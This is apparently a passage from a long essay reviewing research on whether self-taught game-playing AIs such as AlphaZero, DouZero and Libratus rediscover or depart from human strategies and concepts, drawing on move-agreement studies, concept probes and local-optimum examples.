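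AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or hand-designed features, but it still agreed with professionals on about half of their moves. Some of that agreement must come from positions with one obvious reply, and a few better moves can decide a game. Even so, the program would not match professionals so often if human play were completely wrong. Some professionals did conclude that human Go was badly mistaken. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to another version, AlphaGo Master, in 2017, and *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". AlphaGo Master had itself started from human games and used hand-designed features.

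### Agreement that rises and then falls

The joseki timelines follow a few short sequences, whereas a measure covering every kind of decision would show whether a learner's play as a whole moves towards human practice or away from it. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports one for DouDizhu, a Chinese card game with hundreds of millions of daily players. One player, the Landlord, competes against a team of two Peasants, and the first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. Players cannot see each other's hands. The rules allow 27,472 combinations of cards, and one hand can offer hundreds of legal plays.

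The program, also called DouZero, learns a value Q(s, a) for playing the cards a in situation s. It generates complete games by self-play. On each turn it chooses the play with the highest value, except for 1% of the time, when it chooses at random. Training then reduces the squared error

(Q(s, a) − r)²

where r is the result at the end of the game. DouZero uses no human games and no search. It also does without the rules for dividing a hand into groups of cards on which some earlier programs relied.

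Zha and colleagues collected 226,230 games by players in the top league of a mobile app. At intervals during DouZero's training, they checked how often it chose the same play as these human experts. Agreement rose for about five days and then fell sharply. As agreement fell, DouZero's score against a program trained to imitate those experts kept rising.

DouZero provides the most direct evidence that learners abandon human strategies as they improve, because its agreement with people fell while its playing strength was still growing. Silver and colleagues also tracked agreement and strength throughout AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but they based their suggestion that its strategy differs from human play on a comparison with a network trained on human games, not on a fall in agreement during training.

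DouZero began to beat the program trained to imitate human experts on points within two days, but its agreement with the experts kept rising until about the fifth day. Only after ten days did it overtake DeltaDou, an earlier program that had performed about as well as top human players, on points. DouZero made that gain while its agreement with the experts was falling, so its later improvement was not limited to exploiting the imitating program.

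The first stage fits the rediscovery view and the second fits the displacement view, but the measurement cannot show how much of the decline in agreement was real abandonment. It counts only DouZero's first choice, so when two plays are almost equally good, a tiny change in their estimated values can turn an agreement into a disagreement. All the test positions also come from human games. As DouZero's style changed, it may have met such positions less often in its own games and become less accurate in them. Zha and colleagues conclude only that the program "may have discovered some novel and stronger strategies", and the percentages do not identify those strategies.

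Some human tactics survived in DouZero's play. In one recorded game, a Peasant's partner had a single card left. DouZero's highest-rated plays were all low single cards, which gave the partner a chance to play the last card and win for both. Nobody had programmed the two Peasants to cooperate this way.

Which strategy is stronger depends on what people choose to reward. Certain powerful combinations, called bombs, double the points at stake. When Zha and colleagues rewarded the program for points, it used bombs cautiously, but when they rewarded it only for winning, it played them aggressively, even in games it was going to lose. A rule such as "save your bombs" could be good advice under one scoring system and poor advice under the other, so a learner that drops it may have a different goal from the people who follow it.

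### Chess openings in four training runs

A program's choices can also differ from human ones by chance. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares the openings that AlphaZero favoured during training with about five centuries of recorded chess. White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained AlphaZero network rates them all about equally. By contrast, most of the earliest recorded human games start with the king's pawn moving two squares (e4), and players only gradually adopted alternatives.

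The researchers measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of move i. An entropy of H bits means that the choice is as unpredictable as a choice among 2ᴴ equally likely moves.

| White's first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million training steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0, 8.1 |
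| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| People, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero settled on a narrower range of opening moves as it trained, while human players have broadened theirs over time. The final figures are not strictly comparable, because AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness that keeps some probability on every move. The earliest human figure also comes from only 135 recorded games. But the difference in direction is large, so AlphaZero arrived at similar openings without repeating the history of human chess.

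AlphaZero quickly found common human openings. After about 25,000 training steps, it began to favour moving the king's pawn (e4) or the queen's pawn (d4) two squares, the two most popular first moves in human chess. At the start, the network gave four standard replies to e4 a combined probability of 20%, as would be expected for any four of 20 moves. By 60,000 steps, it gave them 80%. AlphaZero also abandoned some moves it had tried. For example, after both sides had advanced their king's pawns, it briefly favoured a second pawn move for White before switching to the usual knight move.

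The Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, illustrates how a program can differ from human tradition. On the third move, White brings out a bishop to attack the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black traditionally replies with the pawn move a6, which challenges the bishop. The main alternative is the Berlin Defence, in which Black brings out the other knight. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, but it became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, adopted it at the highest level.

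McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the traditional pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. A researcher who had trained only one network might therefore have concluded either that AlphaZero had rejected the traditional reply or that it had confirmed human judgement, depending on the run. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, which would explain why chance could decide between them. All four networks still favoured a reply that strong human players use.

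Kramnik also compared successive versions of AlphaZero, using 100 games from each pairing, before seeing the researchers' other results. He judged that the version saved after 16,000 training steps valued the pieces crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. The version from 32,000 steps valued pieces well but evaluated attacks on the king poorly, and later versions improved on that. People also learn the values of the pieces early, so the order was similar to a human student's, unlike with ladders in Go.

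Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term strategy. McGrath and colleagues tested this by playing versions from different stages of training against each other from ten tactical and ten strategic openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained about 365 Elo rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the strategic ones. They treat this small difference as circumstantial evidence.

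### Strategies that people had rejected

In poker, some of the best-known ways machines departed from human play were moves that people already knew about and thought were mistakes. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and colleagues, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown explains that human players usually bet in proportion to the pot, the money already at stake. With $100 in the pot, they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Such extreme overbets (bets larger than the pot) put opponents with very strong hands in a difficult position, because they had to decide whether Libratus held the only better hand or was bluffing.

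Weak poker players made huge bets, or overbets, before Libratus did, usually for no good reason. Brown thinks this is why strong players had ignored the strategy for so long. Libratus dropped the human rule against overbets and showed that they work in the right situations and with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs. The rule was reasonable advice for players who could not manage that mixture.

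Libratus used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, which records how much better each alternative action would have done and gradually shifts probability towards the actions with the best record. Zha and colleagues list Libratus among the variants of that method, but Dharna and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a neural-network agent. Libratus shows that a program can depart from human strategy through repeated self-play without any neural network.

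Pluribus, a successor that beat professionals at six-player poker, confirmed some human advice and contradicted some. Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's 2019 paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes an example of each. Limping means joining a hand by matching the minimum opening bet instead of raising it, and strong players advise against it for almost everyone at the table. Pluribus tried limping early in its self-play and gradually gave it up, except in the one position where the rules have already made the player pay half of that bet. A donk bet is one made to open a round by a player who only matched the previous bet. Conventional advice calls this a mistake, but Pluribus did it far more often than professionals.

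Pluribus arrived at the same rule against limping that human players follow, with the same exception, after trying limping itself rather than copying the rule from people. This supports the human advice more strongly than agreement from a program trained on professional games would.

An older example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned by self-play to estimate the chance of winning from each position. In his 1995 article *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro describes several opening rolls for which experts had long favoured "slotting", which means leaving a piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing the point next turn. TD-Gammon instead moved one of its rearmost pieces, and many experts adopted that move after analysing it. The program departed from expert practice even though, according to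 Silver and colleagues, it used input features designed by humans.

### Risk and cooperation

A human rule can also survive among experts because they want something slightly different from what the program maximises. Diplodocus, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players command European powers and cannot talk to each other. Its training incorporated substantial human knowledge, but it still adopted plans that experienced players avoid. As Germany, traditionally an army-based power, it built mainly fleets and left its western border weak. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units, but it later recaptured the territory and finished in a very strong position.

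Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whom Dharna and colleagues interviewed, says people learn to wait, see which neighbour seems friendly and then cooperate with that neighbour. This makes their results more consistent, but he suspects that experts would score better on average if they copied Diplodocus's German opening. He does not play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. He plays a milder version instead, trying to secure safe areas early rather than always defending his home territory.

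In much simpler games, learning agents have clearly rediscovered known strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated play, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In one set of experiments, ordinary learning agents kept betraying each other, but agents trained with a method called LOLA, which takes into account how an agent's actions will change what its opponent learns, arrived at tit-for-tat. The researchers supplied no strategy, but their choice of learning method determined whether the agents found tit-for-tat.

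A follow-up method, M-FOS, found a form of extortion that lets a player claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Theorists had described the strategy at most a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that, with slightly different timing, people would have recorded it as a machine discovery. Whether a strategy counts as new or rediscovered depends on when people found it, so the distinction is weak evidence about the learner.

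### How human players changed

People have changed their own play in response to these programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It rates each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better moves and more often played moves not found in earlier records. Novel moves also became more closely associated with good decisions.

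This association may have arisen because the programs encouraged players to experiment, or because players copied moves that were new to human records but that the programs already played. A copied move would raise both novelty and quality. Shin and colleagues argue that blind copying is not the whole explanation, and that the programs have led people to explore more for themselves.

There is better evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of Go moves stayed fairly stable until a free neural-network program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.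 The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

A later study found a smaller change in the openings. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. He concentrated on the first two moves, which largely determine the family of openings to which a game belongs. To measure change from one period to the next, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of openings, P and Q:

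JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The JSD is zero if players choose each opening as often in one period as in the other, and it grows as their choices diverge.

The divergence rose sharply in 2018, then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Openings became moderately more varied, but no major new family appeared. Players had changed their openings far more in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals began experimenting radically without any computer. Beheim describes AI's influence as modest and short-lived, and suggests that human and machine play have converged.

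The measure compares each year with the year before, so a single lasting change would also produce one spike followed by low values. The return to normal therefore does not mean that players went back to their old openings. Players could also have kept the same first two moves while replacing the joseki that follow. Beheim's result is compatible with Shin and colleagues' result if most of the new ideas came after the first few moves. AlphaGo Zero's innovations would fit this pattern, since its new variation began with a familiar invasion.

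His history also shows that professionals can abandon a move for reasons other than its results. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. The move had a respectable win rate, but it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. A superhuman program may now have similar authority. If players adopt its moves partly because the program is strong, the popularity of those moves is weak evidence that they are better than the moves they replaced.

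Human play was becoming more like machine play well before 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a study in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero chose a move for each position in 300 years of human Go games. The more recent the game, the more often the program's move matched the human player's. For most of that period people had no strong program to copy, so they must have moved towards its choices through their own experience. This trend favours the rediscovery view. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when a program of this kind became publicly available, which suggests that players had begun to learn from it directly.

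Any fixed figure for agreement between programs and professionals is hard to interpret, because professionals learn from the programs. AlphaGo Zero's network matched about half of the moves in a set of professional games collected by 2017. The same network would probably match more moves in games from the 2020s, because professionals have since studied programs like it. Poker professionals now routinely train with programs, and Brown says that overbets have become much more common in high-stakes games. A researcher who compared Libratus with today's professionals would find a smaller gap than its opponents faced in 2017.

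## Human concepts inside trained networks

A program's moves are weak evidence of the concepts behind them, because two players can choose the same move for different reasons. A chess program might defend its king because it has an internal measure of king safety, or because it has learned thousands of separate patterns in which that move won. Researchers can look for such a measure directly, since they can record everything a network computes, but this is difficult because the record consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

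### How a probe works

A probe predicts the value of a named concept from those numbers. McGrath and colleagues, who compared AlphaZero's openings with human ones, also used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They defined each concept as a function c that gives a number for any position. A simple one equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one is mobility, which Stockfish 8 calculates by comparing how freely the two sides' pieces can move.
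2. They ran positions from human games through the network and recorded its activity z at one layer. The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers.
3. They fitted the probe g(z) = w·z + b, choosing the weights w and the constant b to bring its predictions close to c on about 100,000 positions. A penalty on large weights pushed most of them to zero. The network itself did not change.
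4. They scored the probe on positions that they had not used for fitting.

For a concept with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the accuracy so that guessing also scores 0.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute king safety from the raw position, and its success would show only that the probe had learned some chess. As a control, McGrath and colleagues applied the same probes to the board itself and to an untrained network. The probes predicted many concepts poorly from both but well from the trained network, so training must have made those concepts easier to extract.

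The board already determines every one of these concepts, so training cannot have added information about the position. But the network's layers can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read, much as decrypting a photograph makes it viewable without adding anything to it.

A high probe score does not show that the network uses the concept. The probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies the concept, or the network may compute the concept without it affecting the move. A researcher could change the concept on the board and see whether the network's output changes, but chess concepts are hard to separate. If a queen stands between its own king and an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check, so either change could explain a different output. Changing the network's activity directly avoids this problem but may produce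 a combination of values that never occurs in a real game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a later study of AlphaZero, used this second method, amplifying a concept to test whether the network used it.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may spread a concept over many units or encode it in a way that a weighted sum cannot recover. For example, a network could mark a vulnerable queen at whichever square it occupies. Because the penalty limits the number of weights, a probe might learn only the squares where players most often lose their queens.

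### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the hand-designed features in Stockfish 8's evaluation function. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They probed every layer at many points in a million-step training run.

Many of the concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. Their scores then rose quickly as AlphaZero settled on common human openings. By 64,000 steps, r² for Stockfish 8's total score, its overall estimate of who is ahead, exceeded 0.75 after the tenth layer.

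AlphaZero trained without human games, and nothing in its training rewarded agreement with Stockfish, so the result supports the rediscovery view more directly than similar moves do. But any two programs that are good at judging who is ahead will often agree, whatever method they use. Probes could also detect narrower concepts, which are better evidence, such as whether the player to move could capture the opposing queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The score for the checkmate threat kept rising through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without its tree search.

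McGrath and colleagues could not read some concepts from AlphaZero, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, which matters to human players because such pawns can block the bishop. A few concepts scored close to zero throughout. Most of the unreadable concepts concerned pawns, and they suspect that their penalty on weights was partly responsible, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces. These failures are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concepts.

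McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its hand-written search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so the researchers suggest that its network has to do some of this calculation. If they are right, AlphaZero's network learned something that programmers had written into Stockfish's search.

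To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's own judgements, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a model in the other direction. It predicted the network's value for a position from a list of concept scores c:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), and each weight shows how strongly a concept is associated with AlphaZero's evaluation. When the list contained only differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the values in chess textbooks after about 128,000 training steps. With a broader list of concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility did not become important until about 32,000. These weights are still correlations, but unlike the probes, they connect the concepts to the network's output.

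### Concepts that fade in later layers

In a well-trained AlphaZero network, three of Stockfish's measures are easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones: threats, the difference in material, and imbalance, which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these measures for further calculations and then either discards them or encodes them in a more complex form.

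This explanation fits threats well, because they remained associated with AlphaZero's evaluation. Imbalance, however, received a small weight in the value model at about 32,000 steps, and the weight soon fell back almost to zero. AlphaZero's early layers therefore contain information about imbalance that seems to play little direct part in its evaluation. Imbalance, at least as Stockfish's programmers defined it, is one of the better candidates for a human concept that a self-taught network represents but does not rely on.

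Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a more general fade and drew a much stronger conclusion from it. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They took six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 chess positions labelled by theme. One was the knight outpost, an advanced square where a knight is hard to drive away.

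In the early layers, the best type of probe correctly identified whether a position had a concept about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens", and that the representations the network uses to win games diverge from human thinking.

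The fade is clear, but McGrath and colleagues' explanation would account for it just as well. A network's last layers have to produce a move, and by then they may no longer need a record of what made it attractive, such as a knight outpost.

Lomasov and colleagues also write that the transformer becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable at chess. However, they examined one finished network, and a later layer of a network is not a stronger player than an earlier one. Testing the claim would require comparing networks of different strengths, as McGrath and colleagues did by probing AlphaZero throughout its training. Many concepts became easier to read from the network as it improved. Stockfish's measure of threats eventually became harder to read, which gives some support for a drift away from particular human formulas.

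The probes may also have failed to detect information that was there. The simpler ones used only the activity from which the transformer computes the probability of a move. A third type used the activity for the whole position, which includes everything available to the simpler probes, but its accuracy was often 10 to 15 percentage points lower, so it must have failed to detect information that they found. All three types showed the same decline in accuracy, so the decline is probably not caused by one method, but low accuracy in the last layers does not show that the concepts are gone.

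Schut and colleagues looked for concepts from the same test suite in AlphaZero's late layers and obtained scores of 0.90 to 0.92. A strong chess network can evidently keep such concepts readable into its late layers. The methods are related, since Lomasov and colleagues adapted one of their probes from this work, but the networks have different architectures. Lomasov and colleagues do not say how the transformer was trained or present it as self-taught, so even if the "alien" reading is correct, it may not apply to systems that learn by self-play.

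Their other experiment used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from such games. When the researchers applied probes fitted on standard chess to these positions, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and accuracy for the other concepts fell too. They interpret the drop as a sign that the transformer relies on memorised patterns. Part of it may come from the probes, which had not been fitted on such positions either. Fitting new probes to Chess960 did not restore the accuracy, but there were only 40 positions for each concept. The transformer's play is more convincing evidence of memorisation, because its rating is about 2750 Elo in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960.

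### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that different networks will learn similar representations. Researchers had found human concepts in several kinds of network before anyone probed AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues mention single units in an image classifier that correspond to mountain tops or snow, and language models that represent the grammatical structure of sentences. Those networks learned from data that people supplied, so AlphaZero, which learned from self-play, is a better test of whether networks develop human concepts on their own.

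When McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, the concepts emerged at similar times and in similar layers. But separate runs favored different replies for Black to the Ruy Lopez. Networks can develop similar representations and still make different choices, so different moves don't necessarily imply different concepts.

The agreement between these runs only modestly supports the hypothesis, because they shared an architecture, a training method and the rules of chess. AlphaZero and the transformer differ more, and probes can detect concepts from the same test suite in both. But probes can detect only concepts that researchers have named, so two networks could share all six of those concepts and have little else in common. McGrath and colleagues tried to break down AlphaZero's activity without naming any concepts in advance, and most of the patterns they found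 in later layers remain unexplained.

### Concepts absent from human games

Some of that unexplained activity might represent chess ideas that people do not have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activity z, so that v·z is larger when the concept is more strongly present.

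They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that the program learned late. For each position, AlphaZero's tree search supplied the sequence of moves it preferred and some worse alternatives. The researchers then looked for the vector with the smallest total weight, ‖v‖₁, that satisfied

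v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ is its activity along a worse one. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced many vectors representing candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They removed 97.6% of the candidates because they weren't teachable.

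A second filter tested novelty. The researchers ran both grandmaster games and AlphaZero's games through the network, and kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector more accurately than the activity from the grandmaster games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Overall, the activity from the two sets of games was not very different. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The comparison also covers only recorded games, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely arises in them.

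Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
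|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept is statistically significant, but if improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would improve about once in every 18 attempts. With about four puzzles per concept at each stage, one lucky guess could change the result for a concept.

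The experiment also had no group of grandmasters who studied random puzzles, although the researchers had used that comparison for the AI students, so the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. It shows that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices after a few examples, but not how much of the improvement came from learning a particular new concept.

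The puzzles show more clearly what was new. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players know all these ideas, but they usually teach that a queen is worth more than those two pieces, and the grandmaster did not find the plan.

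Schut and colleagues suspect that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero forms its own. If they are right, the program has kept many human concepts but abandoned some of the rules about when to apply them. Their method cannot show whether they are right because it produces example positions instead of a written description, and any description would make a new idea sound like familiar ones.

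In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why Stockfish 18, whose evaluation is now a neural network, prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a motif, a short program that tests whether a position has a certain feature. A good motif should be true of positions that follow the preferred move and false for positions where the advantage has disappeared. Press and Golubev scored each motif by its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions.

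The models did badly when simply asked for explanations. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%, partly because it relied on details such as the exact squares of the two queens. Press and Golubev then had the models build a library of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and choose explanations from it. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest among the eight models. When the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best motif from all eight models' selections, the score reached 66%.

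That last figure is inflated, because some motifs will fit a small set of test positions by luck. Still, the gap suggests that recognisable chess ideas can account for more of Stockfish's preferences than the models' own explanations did, and that part of the difficulty is knowing which idea applies. Schut and colleagues suspect something similar about people. But Press and Golubev tested whether motifs predict which positions Stockfish rates highly, not whether its network computes those motifs.

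## Whether human knowledge is a local optimum

Self-taught programs represent many of the concepts that people use and still play better than people do. One explanation is that human play is a local optimum, even if the concepts behind it are good. To state this exactly, let J(π) be the value of a policy π, such as its chance of winning against a given set of opponents, and let h be the policy that people follow. The claim is that

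J(π) ≤ J(h) for every policy π close to h, but J(π) > J(h) for some policy π further away.

Which policies count as close depends on the learner. A program that adjusts its move probabilities slightly after each game can reach only nearby policies, while a program that searches whole sequences of moves can compare policies that differ in several places at once. J also depends on the other players, which matters a great deal in cooperative games.

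The claim often comes with the advice that a learner should not start from human play. That advice is right only if a learner that starts there gets stuck and one that starts elsewhere ends up with something better.

AlphaGo's training contradicts the strict claim that human play is a local optimum. Reinforcement learning changed the human-imitating network in small steps, and the result easily beat the original, which could not have happened if the original had already been at a local optimum. A weaker version of the claim could still be true. If J is a landscape in which better policies are higher up, human play may lie partway up one of the lower hills. A learner that starts there and always climbs would then improve on human play but never reach the highest hill.

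### A better strategy beyond a worse one

Suppose that a strategy has two parts, an opening and a plan for the rest of the game, and that each part has an old version, which people use, and a new one. The old opening with the old plan wins 55% of games. The new opening with the new plan wins 60%, but a mixture of old and new wins only 50%, because the parts do not fit together. If a learner chooses the new version of each part with probability p, independently, its chance of winning is

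V(p) = 0.55(1 − p)² + 0.50 · 2p(1 − p) + 0.60p² = 0.55 − 0.1p + 0.15p²

The slope of this curve is −0.1 + 0.3p, which is negative below p = 1/3 and positive above it. A learner that imitates people starts near p = 0. When it tries the new opening, it usually follows it with an old plan and loses more often, so it learns to stop playing that opening. A learner that starts at p = 1/2 follows the new opening with the new plan often enough to win more, so it keeps improving until it reaches the better strategy.

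At p = 1/2, the learner has about a 54% chance of winning, slightly below the 55% that people achieve, and it does not overtake them until p = 2/3. A researcher who stopped both runs early would wrongly conclude that the human start was better.

The example favors the learner that starts from scratch, because it gives each part only two versions. With ten versions of each part, a random start would choose the new one only a tenth of the time, and the outcome would depend on how the learner did with the other eight. Learning from scratch gives the learner a different starting point, but not necessarily a better one.

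A learner near human play can also escape the local optimum if it searches far enough ahead to try the new opening and the new plan together, since it will then find the 60% directly. This may be how AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, found its shoulder hit against Lee Sedol.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes how changing opponents can also move a learner out of a local optimum. In its example, a player places black stones alone on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a ring of stones around the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Once an opponent places white stones, the game is Go, and every improvement by one side gives the other a new problem.

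In the two-part example, suppose opponents learn to counter the old strategy until it wins only 48% of games. The curve becomes V(p) = 0.48 + 0.04p + 0.08p², which rises everywhere, so even a learner that starts with human play will now leave it. But strategies can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who keeps switching to the best reply never makes lasting progress. Successful self-play programs therefore usually play against many of their older versions as well as the latest one.

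Leibo and colleagues presume that AlphaGo Zero dropped some joseki late in training because it found them inferior. That is likely, given how much stronger the program became, but a learner can also drop a good sequence because its current opponent happens to handle it well.

### A good strategy that beginners cannot play

Learning from scratch can also leave a program on the lower hill. Suppose that people know a line of five moves that wins 60% of games if the player gets every move right and 40% otherwise, and that a simple alternative wins 50%. If the player finds each right move with probability a, the line wins with probability

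W(a) = 0.40 + 0.20a⁵

A beginner who is right half the time completes the line in about 3% of games and so wins about 41% of the time, which makes the simple alternative look much better. An expert who is right 98% of the time completes it in 90% of games and wins about 58%. The line becomes worthwhile only for a player who is right more than about 87% of the time.

A learner that starts from random play will therefore drop the line and then get no practice at it. The 50% alternative is then the local optimum, and the human line is a better solution far from it. A learner that first imitates experts starts past the threshold and keeps the line. The flying dagger, a long and intricate corner sequence in Go, may be a real example.

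The two examples differ only in whether people have already found the play that is hard to discover. Human experience keeps a learner away from a combination that people have missed, but if people have spent generations perfecting a sequence that is useless until it is nearly perfect, their experience is the easiest way to reach it. A real game probably contains many situations of both kinds, so human knowledge could be a local optimum in one opening but not in another.

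### The penalty for straying from human play

Developers who start from human data sometimes also penalise the learner for moving away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used such a penalty to train Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program that opened as Germany with fleets. Let τ(a) be the probability that people choose action a, Q(a) the value of that action, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy π should maximise

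Σ π(a)Q(a) − β KL(π‖τ)

The first term rewards good actions, and the second charges the policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play. At the maximum, with the probabilities adding up to 1, the quantity Q(a) − β log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action the policy uses, since otherwise shifting some probability from one action to another would help. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

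The learner multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. When β is large, the factors are nearly equal and the policy copies people, but as β shrinks, the policy depends more and more on value.

Suppose that people play one move half the time and another once in 10,000 games, and that the rare move wins five percentage points more often. People then favour the familiar move by 5,000 to 1. With β = 0.01, the difference in value multiplies the odds of the rare move by e⁵, or about 148, but it is still about 34 times less likely than the familiar one. With β = 0.001, the factor is e⁵⁰, and the learner plays the rare move almost every time. So a weak penalty lets a learner adopt a move that people almost never play.

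If people never play a move, so that τ(a) = 0, then π(a) = 0 however good the move is, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

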